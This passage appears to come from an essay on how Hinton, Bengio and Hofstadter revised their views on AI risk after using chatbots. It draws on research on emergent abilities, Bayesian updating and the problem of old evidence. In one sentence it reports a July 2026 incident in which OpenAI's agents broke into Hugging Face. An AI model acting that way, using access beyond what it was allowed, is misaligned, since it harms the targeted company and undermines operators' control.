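The middle part is the chance that someone misuses the system, loses control of it, or both. With invented values of 0.3 for P_B, 0.4 for P_C and 0.5 for P_D, the middle part is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. If P_A is 0.1, the risk is 0.1 × 0.58 × 0.5, or 2.9%. If a few months of using a chatbot raise someone's estimate of P_A to 0.5, their estimate of the risk rises to 14.5%, with the other values unchanged.

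Bengio thought the chatbots had also taught him about the other terms. Anyone could give ChatGPT a harmful task in ordinary language, without knowing how to program. Developers could cheaply retrain a harmless system for a malicious purpose, and AutoGPT, a program released that spring, had turned a chatbot into an agent that pursued a goal on the internet. His concern grew gradually over the winter and spring, and at first was largely about people misusing such systems. He signed the open letter in March and said in Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* that he probably would not have done so a year earlier.

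He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. This reading could have alarmed him even without the chatbots. He told Lovely that people have to read about the topic to understand the risks, and that perhaps five years earlier he would have said "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want".

Bengio was open about his feelings. He had a 20-month-old grandchild whom he loved very much and who was "very present" in his thoughts. Thinking about the child made it harder for him to put the possible dangers of AI aside, though he does not claim that this is evidence about what AI will do.

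He also thought that his feelings had misled him before 2023. Most people want to believe that their work does good, so they look for reassuring arguments when someone suggests that it may not. On the radio he said that this belief was "more psychologically comfortable" for a researcher. If he was right, he changed his mind partly because he corrected an old bias, not only because he learned something new about AI. He did not claim to be free of bias afterwards, and he asked people with strong positions on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

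Bengio's public alarm does not show exactly how probable he thought catastrophe was. He explained why by retelling a story about the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio wanted scientists to claim only what they could support, but he wanted decision-makers to act as Szilard did.

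### Bengio since 2023

By February 2026 Bengio had become more hopeful, according to The Singju Post (2026), and was working on systems that are "safe by design". That November he gave a darker interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Asked about his past work, he said that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier, and that he had focused on the good side of his research. This is consistent with his remark in 2023 that ChatGPT's command of language was unexpected, because he could not easily have known when a machine would speak so well, but he had heard the arguments about danger since he supervised Krueger.

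In the same interview he said that he now expected trouble earlier. He mentioned the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He revised his view in response to these public events and did not describe using any of the systems himself. His change of mind in 2023 had accompanied several months of personal use.

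### Hofstadter's older fear

Hofstadter was afraid of AI years before ChatGPT was released. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, describes a meeting at Google in May 2014 in "Terrified", the prologue to her book *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She and Hofstadter met about 20 Google engineers, some of whom had chosen their careers after reading his *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He told them he was terrified, and they looked mystified, even embarrassed. Mitchell took her fuller quotations from an interview she did with him afterwards, but her book came out three years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have influenced the account.

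Two earlier programs had shaken Hofstadter. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter told the engineers that he had been "dead wrong".

The second was EMI, a program that wrote music in the styles of famous composers. Hofstadter played one of its imitation Chopin mazurkas on his piano and was deeply troubled, because it was coherent and sounded reasonably like Chopin. He later ran a blind test at the Eastman School of Music, where a pianist played a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI. Many of the teachers there took EMI's piece for the real one. Hofstadter's firsthand encounter was much like those of 2023, and he followed it with a better test than either Hinton or Bengio has described,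 though it used only one pair of pieces.

In 2014, Hofstadter mainly feared that intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce. If a small chip could trivialise a mind like Chopin's, he told Mitchell, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about." He doubted predictions that machines would soon surpass people, but they still disturbed him, and he did not want his children to be "left in the dust". Mitchell remained unconvinced that human-level AI was near.

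In public, Hofstadter mostly criticised AI as shallow. In his New York Times column *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’* (2023), David Brooks recalls a 2018 article in which Hofstadter wrote that Google Translate did not even know that "words stand for things". Hofstadter judged GPT-3 similarly in 2022. His private fear is consistent with his public criticism only if he thought that existing programs were poor and that better ones might come.

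### Hofstadter in the summer of 2023

In the podcast with Amy Jo Kim, released at the end of June, Hofstadter said that better systems had come. Part of him thought machines would eclipse people in 5 years, part thought 20, and part had no idea. He traced the collapse of his beliefs to chess, Go, translation and poetry as well as to chatbots, and he again spoke of humanity being "left in the dust". He had long feared this, but now he believed it might happen soon.

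Hofstadter told Kim he was completely surprised that language models are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction, from input to output. He had never thought that deep thinking could come from a network without loops, and in *I Am a Strange Loop* he had tried to explain how a self could arise from a system that refers back to itself. His picture was incomplete, since a language model adds each word it produces to the text it reads before producing the next, which creates a limited loop. But his surprise concerned a theory he had held for decades, so it is better evidence that he changed his mind than general amazement would be.

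Brooks telephoned Hofstadter in July. Hofstadter had long held that intelligence means finding the essence of a situation, usually by analogy. For example, if a man fails to get something and then says he never wanted it, a listener who thinks of sour grapes has found the essence. Hofstadter said that AI had not been able to do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time, and he asked how anyone could then say that it lacked understanding. Like Hinton with his jokes, he had chosen his criterion in advance, but Brooks does not report any specific question that Hofstadter asked ChatGPT.

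That same month Hofstadter published a critical essay on GPT-4 in The Atlantic. A reader had sent him a text in which GPT-4, writing as Hofstadter, explained why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that he called the text "a travesty from top to bottom". He said he was baffled that so many insightful friends let such systems do intellectual work for them. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him calling the models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery.

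Hofstadter knew why he had written his own book, so he could judge GPT-4's answer better than anyone, and it was wrong. The failure does not refute what he told Kim, since he had also said that the systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. It fits less well with what he told Brooks. In The Atlantic he described the chatbot as "chatting randomly away", but at about the same time he suggested that such programs might be thinking. Perhaps he saw some of both in the systems, or perhaps his opinion was still changing and depended on what he had read recently.

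A contributor to *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, an online discussion, tried a few of Hofstadter's test questions that GPT-3 had failed and found that GPT-4 answered them correctly. However, Hofstadter had published the questions in 2022, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them.

### The three cases side by side

The changes of mind by Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter are not three independent pieces of evidence about AI. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had come to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". That makes their agreement more impressive, but they had seen the same generation of systems and had worked in the same field for decades. By July Bengio was also citing Hinton's argument about digital computers. Hofstadter told Kim that he had watched an interview in which Hinton spoke of regretting part of his life's work.

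| | Hinton | Bengio | Hofstadter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System used** | PaLM, later ChatGPT | ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | GPT-3 in 2022; in 2023 he discussed ChatGPT and GPT-4 but described few trials of his own |
| **What surprised him** | It explained why his jokes were funny | Its command of language, and better reasoning apparently without a new design | It could find the essence of a situation, using a network without loops |
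| **What he already believed** | The brain would stay superior; machines would overtake people in 30 to 50 years | Russell's argument about control was sound, but human-level AI was decades to centuries away | Machines could think in principle, but only in the remote future; the prospect terrified him |
| **What changed** | 5 to 20 years; digital systems may learn better than brains | 5 to 20 years; he signed the open letter and turned his research to safety | Machines may eclipse people soon, on no fixed date |
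| **What else was going on** | His brain-like computers had failed; he was 75 and leaving Google | His own research on reasoning, reading on AI safety, a young grandchild | Earlier shocks from chess and music programs, Hinton's public alarm, worry about fake text |

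## The view that the encounters gave new information

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter each described a machine doing something they had not thought it could do yet. On the reading most favourable to them, this was new information, and they would have been surprised even if they had followed the published measurements closely. Language models were getting steadily better at predicting text, but nobody knew how to work out from this which abilities the next model would have, so someone had to try it to find out.

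### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), published two months before Google's PaLM paper, reported that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls so reliably with scale that developers can plan investments around it. The paper also noted that a model's score on a particular task can nonetheless stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply.

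One of their examples is adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Anyone who had tested only the small versions would have concluded that these models could not learn to add.

A model's loss can fall smoothly while an ability appears suddenly, because the loss is an average over all the text and any one task is a tiny part of it. As an invented example, suppose that one word in 100,000 belongs to an explanation of a joke, and that a larger model cuts its loss on those words from 5 to 1. That lowers the average loss by 0.00004, which is too little to notice on the curve, even though the model has gone from very bad to competent at explaining jokes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where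 seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called these abilities "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and the name stuck. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning steps before answering improved its results only at around 100 billion parameters. They also counted dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than guessing. They thought larger models might well succeed at these tasks, but they had no way to calculate how large the models would need to be.

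OpenAI could predict only part of how GPT-4 would turn out. Shortly after the training run started, it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) claimed only that OpenAI could predict "some aspects" of the model's performance. A month later, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that it was largely impossible to predict when models would start to show specific skills.

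### Whether the jumps are real

In 2023 the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. A sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a three-digit answer right with probability p³. Applied to GPT-3's addition scores, this formula implies that the versions below 6 billion parameters got fewer than 22% of the digits right, the 13-billion version 43% and the largest 93%. This rise is much more gradual than the rise in whole-answer scores, from 1% to 8% to 80%.

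They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. A test of 100 questions will usually miss a success rate of one in a thousand. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

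If most abilities improve gradually, someone tracking the right measure might have predicted that chatbots would learn to explain jokes. But Hinton judged explanations as all-or-nothing, as most people would, because an explanation that finds the pun but misses the point is a bad one. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this, writing that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences and that they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds. Hinton could have predicted the ability from a smooth curve only if someone had plotted one for joke explanations, and if he had known how good each part of an explanation had to be before the whole satisfied him.

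Other researchers doubted the smoother measures. For multiple-choice questions, the Stanford group had used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that this score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose one model gives 70% to the first of four options and 10% to each of the others, whatever the question is, and another always gives 25% to each. If the right answers are evenly spread among the options, the first model's Brier score is 1.02 and the second's is 0.75, so a change from the first to the second would look like progress. According to the review *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the same research found that abilities appear once the loss falls to a tipping point, and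 that the tipping point remains under continuous measures.

The three researchers who wrote the mirage paper then worked with others on a study of why predictions remained so hard. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks through five families of models. On the benchmark they used as their main illustration, the probability that a model gave to the right answer rose closely with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the result rose closely with computing power for only about 40%, and accuracy was even harder to predict.

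This happens because a bigger model may also give a wrong answer a higher probability. If the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 6% while that of a wrong one rises from 1% to 8%, the model has improved on the smooth measure but now gets the question wrong. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability, although it had removed some of the jumps in 2023.

Later work has added reasons to expect surprises. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, on many tasks, some models succeed reliably while others of the same size, differing only in their random starting values, fail entirely. Larger models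 are more likely to succeed. If that holds for the largest models, a model's size determines only how likely it is to have a given ability. But the experiments in the 2026 paper used models of at most 410 million parameters, less than a thousandth of PaLM's 540 billion.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how suddenly the abilities appear. For judging Hinton and Bengio, it matters more that by 2024 even the critics of emergence had found that the loss curve mostly did not predict what the next model could do.

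### A joke that nobody had published

Benchmark scores measure abilities directly, so they provide information that the loss curve leaves out. But test questions leak into training text, and *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that outsiders cannot tell recall from real skill when companies keep that text secret. Testing a model with a newly invented joke avoids this problem. The tester also sees everything the model produces, good or bad, whereas a paper prints selected examples.

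It is not certain that the jokes were Hinton's own. In the transcript on the PBS website, he says that PaLM could explain "my jokes were funny", which is ungrammatical. The captions for the same interview from OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, read "why jokes were funny". The captions also contain errors (in them, PaLM could not explain the jokes, which the following lines contradict), but "why" makes better sense here. The evidence that Hinton invented a joke for PaLM therefore comes from Wired's report.

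One good explanation of a new joke is strong evidence that a model can explain at least some jokes, because there are countless ways to get the explanation wrong. A single right answer to a four-option question is much weaker evidence, since guessing works one time in four. But a good explanation does not show how the model produced it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) says that claims of emergence assume that a model is not relying on memorised text or other shortcuts. Using a joke invented on the spot rules out a memorised answer, but the model could still be using a shortcut, because a new joke is usually an old kind of joke in new words.

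### Predictions that failed

Hinton's joke test carries weight because, as he told Wired, he had predicted that machines would not pass it for a long time. In 2026 he said that explaining jokes "had always been a criterion for me", according to CEOInterviews. But he made both statements after PaLM's success, so they depend on his memory of what he used to say.

A failed prediction shows that at least one of the beliefs behind it was wrong, but not which one. Hinton believed that explaining a joke takes understanding and that machines were a long way from understanding. When PaLM explained jokes, he kept the belief about jokes and gave up the one about machines. Hofstadter had done the opposite when Deep Blue won at chess, giving up his belief that winning took general intelligence.

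Either response can be reasonable. Deep Blue could only play chess, so Hofstadter had good reason to think it had won without general intelligence. PaLM could do many other things with language, which made it harder for Hinton to treat its joke explanations as a narrow trick. He therefore learned something from the failed prediction, but how much he learned about machines depends on how much understanding it takes to explain a joke.

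Others besides Hinton got this wrong. *Emergence* (2025) reports that ChatGPT seemed to have capabilities that some people had thought were a decade away or even impossible. If many specialists did not expect an ability, the published data had probably not made it obvious. But Bengio's former student Krueger was not much surprised, so the data did not mislead everyone.

### Bengio's search for failures

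The search for failures that Bengio describes in his essay is better evidence than the "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT that Time reported. He asked questions that he expected the chatbot to get wrong, so he learned more from each good answer than he would have from a good answer to an easy question.

The number of questions matters too. If a system fails on one hard question in ten, someone who asks 30 of them has about a 4% chance of seeing no failure, and someone who asks five has a 59% chance. Thirty good answers in a row would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the system fails on fewer than one in ten, but five would show very little.

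Bengio concluded only that ChatGPT could produce the appearance of reasoning "in most cases", and he gave no figures. Still, he first judged it unfavourably, then kept testing it and changed his mind, even though his first verdict suited his own research.

### The missing ingredient

The scaling laws that Kaplan and his colleagues found were compatible with Bengio's earlier view that deliberate reasoning would require a new design. A model's loss could keep falling as it learned more facts and better grammar, even if its reasoning stayed poor.

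A similar argument had already failed. Word in Context tests a model's ability to tell whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one example, even at its largest size. Brown and his colleagues, who built GPT-3, suggested that the cause might be that it reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM also read in only one direction, but it beat chance when researchers scaled it from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion. Wei and colleagues pointed this out in June 2022, nine months before OpenAI released GPT-4.

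To Bengio, the same thing seemed to be happening with reasoning in GPT-4. He guessed that OpenAI had kept the same basic design, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives this guess some support. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from small models "trained using the same methodology", so it did not need a new method to scale up from them. That method could still have differed from the one it used for GPT-3.

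Even if Bengio was right about the design, the appearance of one ability through scale does not guarantee that others will follow. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that lower loss did not improve performance equally on every kind of task, and suggests that some abilities may never appear in models of this type, however large. Bengio did not claim in 2023 that they would. He still thought that machines lacked aspects of reasoning, though GPT-4 had changed his estimate of how much was missing.

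### What an expert can see

A layperson who asked GPT-4 Bengio's questions and got the same answers would have learned less from them than he did. She would not have known that earlier systems failed on such questions, that researchers had published reasons to expect further failures, or that OpenAI had probably not changed the basic design. She might have been just as amazed by a good translation, which computers had been producing for years.

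Hinton told PBS that anyone who has written a computer program knows that "playing with things" soon shows that you had not really understood what was going on. He was explaining why companies should run many small experiments on their systems before the systems get out of control. He did not apply the remark to jokes, but it fits his case. He had a detailed idea of what language models could not do, so a single result could show him that the idea was wrong, which it could not do for someone with no expectations.

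Expertise helps less with discovering that an ability exists. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a chatbot accepts any input, so even its developers may not know about some of its abilities until somebody types the right thing. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3, which players found would discuss any topic if given the right inputs. A benchmark tests only what its designers thought to ask, and a large number of curious users will try things the designers would not have included. Amateurs and Turing Award winners alike therefore have a reason to use the systems as well as read their scores.

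### What the objections leave standing

Hinton may have tried only a few jokes. One good explanation is enough to refute the prediction that machines would not explain a new joke for a long time, but it is far from enough to show that they do so reliably or how well PaLM understood jokes in general. Nobody knows how many cases Bengio's search covered, and this is a bigger problem for him because he drew a conclusion about most cases.

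Neither man published what he typed, which weakens the joke as a held-out test. Others also have to trust Bengio that his later questions were as hard as his earlier ones. The lack of records weakens the argument about the missing ingredient much less, because Word in Context is a public test with published scores and other people could try GPT-4's reasoning for themselves.

People also tend to remember a machine's successes better than its failures. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, annotated Hinton's interview on the American television programme 60 Minutes. His *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* concluded that Hinton was right about the stakes but wrong about some of the science. Forgetting PaLM's failures could not have turned a bad explanation of a joke into a good one, so selective memory alone does not explain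 why the prediction failed. But Hinton may remember the explanation as better than it was, and he has forgotten the joke. Bengio's account is less exposed to this problem because he wrote it within a year and described ChatGPT's mistakes as well as its successes.

Finally, both men could have read about some of these abilities. A careful reader of the PaLM paper could have learned from its joke explanations that Hinton's prediction had failed. Trying a joke himself gave Hinton an example that Google's researchers had not selected, which was informative, but less so than discovering that the ability existed. Bengio had less to read in advance because he tried GPT-4 the same spring OpenAI released it. The gap between loss and abilities explains why the two men could not have learned what the models could do from the scaling laws, but it does not answer this objection, because other published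 work described some of those abilities.

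## The view that the encounters made known trends feel real

On 4 April 2022, more than seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that one of its language models could explain jokes that did not appear anywhere on the web. Announcements like this one support the view that Hinton and Bengio learned little from chatbots. On this view, the facts that alarmed them in 2023 were already public, and using the systems only made those facts feel real.

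### What an attentive reader could have known

The scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper had been public since 2020. In April 2022 PaLM added explanations of new jokes, which Google's researchers tested in much the same way as Hinton did. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) wrote in the announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, that the model could explain new jokes well. According to The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it’s great at analyzing them* (2022), the researchers had made up all the jokes themselves but acknowledged that they shared abstract premises, such as wordplay, with existing jokes. One of them, also printed in The Decoder's *Google PaLM* that month, played on the word "pod", meaning both a group of whales and a cluster of Google's AI chips. The researchers gave PaLM two worked examples, typed "Explain this joke" and marked where the new joke began.

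If Wired dated Hinton's joke correctly, he tried it the following winter, repeating an experiment his own company had published. If the date he gave on PBS is right, he may have tried it at about the same time as the researchers.

Bengio changed his mind partly because GPT-4 reasoned better without, as far as he could tell, a new design. Narang and Chowdhery's announcement had reported something similar eleven months earlier. PaLM used what they called a "well-established recipe", and when prompted to write out its steps, it solved 58% of a set of school arithmetic questions. Children aged 9 to 12, for whom the questions were meant, averaged 60%. PaLM's average score on 58 tasks from the BIG-bench collection kept rising with size, with no sign of levelling off. Bengio does not mention PaLM in his essay.

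A sceptic who read the announcement in 2022 could reasonably have waited to see more. The company was describing its own product, and it gave one joke as an example without saying how often PaLM's explanations failed. Outsiders could not try the model for almost another year. The arithmetic score was only three points above the previous record, which a version of GPT-3 had set with special training and a calculator.

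### Why a foreseeable change of mind is a bad sign

If Hinton and Bengio could have foreseen what would alarm them, they should have been alarmed sooner. This follows from a rule of probability that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, explains with an example from the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, complained in 1631 that the courts treated fear in prison as proof of guilt, and treated calm as proof too, since witches were supposed to feign innocence. But if fear makes guilt more likely, calm has to make it less likely. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a possible observation E:

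P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after looking at the evidence, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each one.

Omar, from the worked example at the start, follows this rule. Before he tries a language model, he thinks there is a 71% chance of human-level AI within 20 years. He has a 94% chance of seeing the model explain his joke, which would raise his estimate to about 73%, and a 6% chance of seeing it fail, which would lower it to about 56%. The weighted average of the two estimates is 71%. He can reasonably predict that he will probably become a little more confident, because the small likely rise balances a large unlikely fall.

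But if Omar can predict that he will be 90% confident after a success, then the confidence he expects to have afterward averages about 88%, although he claims to be at 71% now. He should either raise his estimate now or, if he thinks the excitement will mislead him, plan to discount its effect.

The rule also limits how likely a person can think it is that their estimate will rise by a given factor. Suppose someone's probability is now p, and there is a chance q that it will later be x times as large. The average of their future probabilities is then at least q × x × p. Since this cannot exceed p, q can be at most 1/x. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% must therefore think it at most 50% likely that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%.

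### Carlsmith's reaction to the new models

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) applied this rule to the alarm of that spring. He had been thinking about AI risk for more than five years, partly for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He noticed that each time a company released a better model, people tried it and became much more worried about AI. He thought this made sense for people who had not expected such rapid progress, but less sense for those who had, including himself.

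He first heard about the danger in 2013 and laughed. Later he read the arguments and found them strong enough to take seriously, but they still felt abstract. He could picture a nuclear war but not a catastrophe caused by AI. For some time he saw his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong.

Carlsmith expected language models to improve quickly, but he was still surprised when he tried one of the models of 2022 and 2023, and he felt that the danger was the "real deal". He had reacted the same way to a spoken conversation with a program, and to a research paper about 25 artificial characters who lived in a simulated village and organised a Valentine's Day party. The paper made him feel that he might be living in a simulation, although a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he had not doubted it.

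He explains the mistake with an example about GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly clever. If they saw that it was, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it proved unimpressive, at 10%. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But a frighteningly clever GPT-6 is hard to imagine in advance, so they put the chance of catastrophe in that case at only 20% and arrive at 18% overall.

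A bet shows what is wrong with this. The same person agrees to sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 turns out frighteningly clever. At 20% the ticket is worth $20, so the sale seems to earn them $10. When GPT-6 arrives and they feel that the chance is 50%, they have to sell a ticket worth $50 for $30. (Carlsmith asks readers to assume that someone could collect the money.)

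Carlsmith had made the same kind of error in print. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then, which implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did. He was therefore predicting that, faced with machines more capable than people, he would feel 92% sure that they would not cause a catastrophe. He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and he more than doubled his estimate.

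Some people should expect to become more worried over time, but only within limits. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and that one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks human-level AI is probably coming, and probably safe, should become somewhat more worried as it approaches. But if the person in the boat jumps to 50% when no sign appears, they have either learned something about the size of the waterfall or had the wrong estimate before.

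Hinton and Bengio do not fit Carlsmith's description of his own mistake, because both said that the models had surprised them. Someone who is truly surprised can change their mind a lot without breaking the rule. If Hinton and Bengio made a mistake, it was earlier, in paying too little attention to published results or giving them too little weight. Carlsmith had given those results weight and was still moved, so he is a clearer example of an encounter making a known trend feel real.

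It is also unclear how much they should have learned from the trend itself. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay recalled how some people had reasoned between about 2018 and 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used for training was doubling every 3.4 months. If that continued, a single training run would cost around a trillion dollars by 2025, so they concluded that the growth would have to stop and that the field would stagnate unless human-level AI came first. The reader added that computing power had in fact been doubling every 6 to 10 months and had produced more progress than the 2020 scaling laws implied. Kearns's figure of a tenfold rise every 1.2 years means a doubling about every four months, so researchers disagree even about the past trend. Someone who followed these measurements closely could have reached a forecast as long as Hinton's.

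Hinton had by then shortened his forecast twice. Someone whose estimates always lag behind the evidence would produce this record, but so would a good forecaster about half the time, because a good forecaster's second change is about as likely to shorten the forecast as to lengthen it.

An avoidable mistake in 2021 also doesn't make the later estimate wrong. Carlsmith warns people not to keep their new estimates low to make their old ones look better. If the old number was far too low, he thinks it best to "just say 'oops'" and adopt the better one. Even if this view is entirely right about Hinton and Bengio, it counts against what they believed before 2023 and doesn't settle whether their later alarm was proportionate.

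### Learning what a known fact implies

It is puzzling how well-known facts could have changed anyone's mind in 2023, because under Bayes' rule a fact that a person is already certain of should have no further effect on their beliefs. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (Glymour, 1980) gave the problem its standard form.

His best-known example is Einstein's theory of gravity. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory could not account for all of the turning. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his theory explained it, and other physicists found the argument enormously forceful. But Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a theory T, given evidence e, as

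P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e)

If everyone already knows e, then P(e) and P(e | T) are both 1, and observing e does not change the probability of the theory T. If people are almost certain of e, observing it can raise that probability only slightly. That is why Omar's estimate barely rises when the model explains his joke.

An obvious reply is to ask how strongly the fact would have supported the theory if nobody had known it yet. Glymour doubts that this question has a definite answer. The French astronomer Le Verrier calculated the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both used an approximation without proving it was sound, so nobody could rule out a mathematical error until Eric Doolittle confirmed the discrepancy by another method in 1912. People came to believe in it gradually, and there was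 no single moment when it became known. Similarly, people who followed language models became a little surer of what the models could do with GPT-3 in 2020, PaLM in 2022 and each demonstration in between.

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) proposed that Einstein became more confident in his theory because he discovered that it implied the motion of Mercury, which he already knew about. If he had designed the theory to produce that result, the result should not have made him more confident.

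The usual theory does not allow for such discoveries because it assumes that a rational person already knows everything that follows logically from their beliefs. Garber thought this absurd. To him, not knowing the smallest prime number above a million was no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He wanted to change the theory so that a person could learn a logical connection much as they learn a fact.

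Hinton's argument about copying fits this view well, because he had long known that digital models can be copied but became convinced of what that implied only in early 2023. Bengio's "one plus one equals two" fits it only in part, because he was combining Russell's argument with a new belief that human-level AI would arrive sooner.

A chatbot could prompt this kind of learning without supplying any new facts. Suppose Ruth had read about PaLM's jokes in April 2022 and stayed at 20% because she never asked herself what they implied. In December she tries ChatGPT, is struck by it and works through the reasoning, which takes her to 71%. She is right to change her mind, though she has known the supporting facts since April.

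This defence works only if Ruth could not predict the change. If working out an implication is like learning a fact, the averaging rule applies to it too. When her estimate was 20%, she could give at most about a 28% chance to ending up at 71%, since 0.28 × 71% is about 20%. If she had suspected in April that thinking it through would probably alarm her, she should have been more worried then.

Philosophers dispute whether Garber solved the problem. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) that no approach like Garber's can, and that ordinary Bayesian theory can deal with old evidence. The more important difficulty for AI is that Garber's answer concerns facts that follow logically from a theory. PaLM's ability to explain a joke does not follow logically from human-level AI being near; at most, it is more likely if human-level AI is near. Two papers from 2015, one by Hartmann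 and Fitelson and one by Sprenger, extended Garber's idea to looser connections like this, but according to *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, their solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Philosophers agree that people sometimes fail to think through what they know, but disagree about how to fit this into a theory of rational belief, and so about how much such a person should change their mind.

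### Alarm as a correction

Bengio suggests another reason why an encounter might improve someone's judgement without giving them new information. He wrote in his essay that before 2023 he was "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe, and that on some days he wished he could still brush such thoughts aside. He put this down to the wish to believe that one's work does good. He told Time that changing his mind was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

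If he was right about himself, his earlier estimate was lower than the evidence justified, and a strong emotional experience could raise it. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance of some danger, but a researcher's attachment to his work keeps his estimate at 10%. If using a chatbot frightens him enough to multiply his odds by six, from 1:9 to 6:9, his estimate rises to 40%. It then matches the evidence, even though the fright was not evidence.

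The same fright would move someone who already believed the correct 40% to 80%, by raising their odds from 4:6 to 24:6. Being frightened doesn't ensure that a belief ends up accurate. To know whether an alarming experience corrected or distorted someone's belief, one needs to know how biased they were beforehand, and Bengio could only guess at his own earlier bias from memory.

Carlsmith also considers when people should trust the reactions they have up close. Someone afraid of flying can predict that they will think a crash much more likely once aboard, but they have no reason to raise their estimate in advance, because they know the fear misleads them. But in a war, Carlsmith trusts a soldier more than a journalist to know what a casualty means, even if the journalist has the accurate count. He thinks AI is more like the war, and he generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more,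 though he calls this a judgement call. He also notes that people sometimes react too little up close, because a machine that does something remarkable while they sit in their usual flat with their usual back pain does not feel like the frightening future they imagined.

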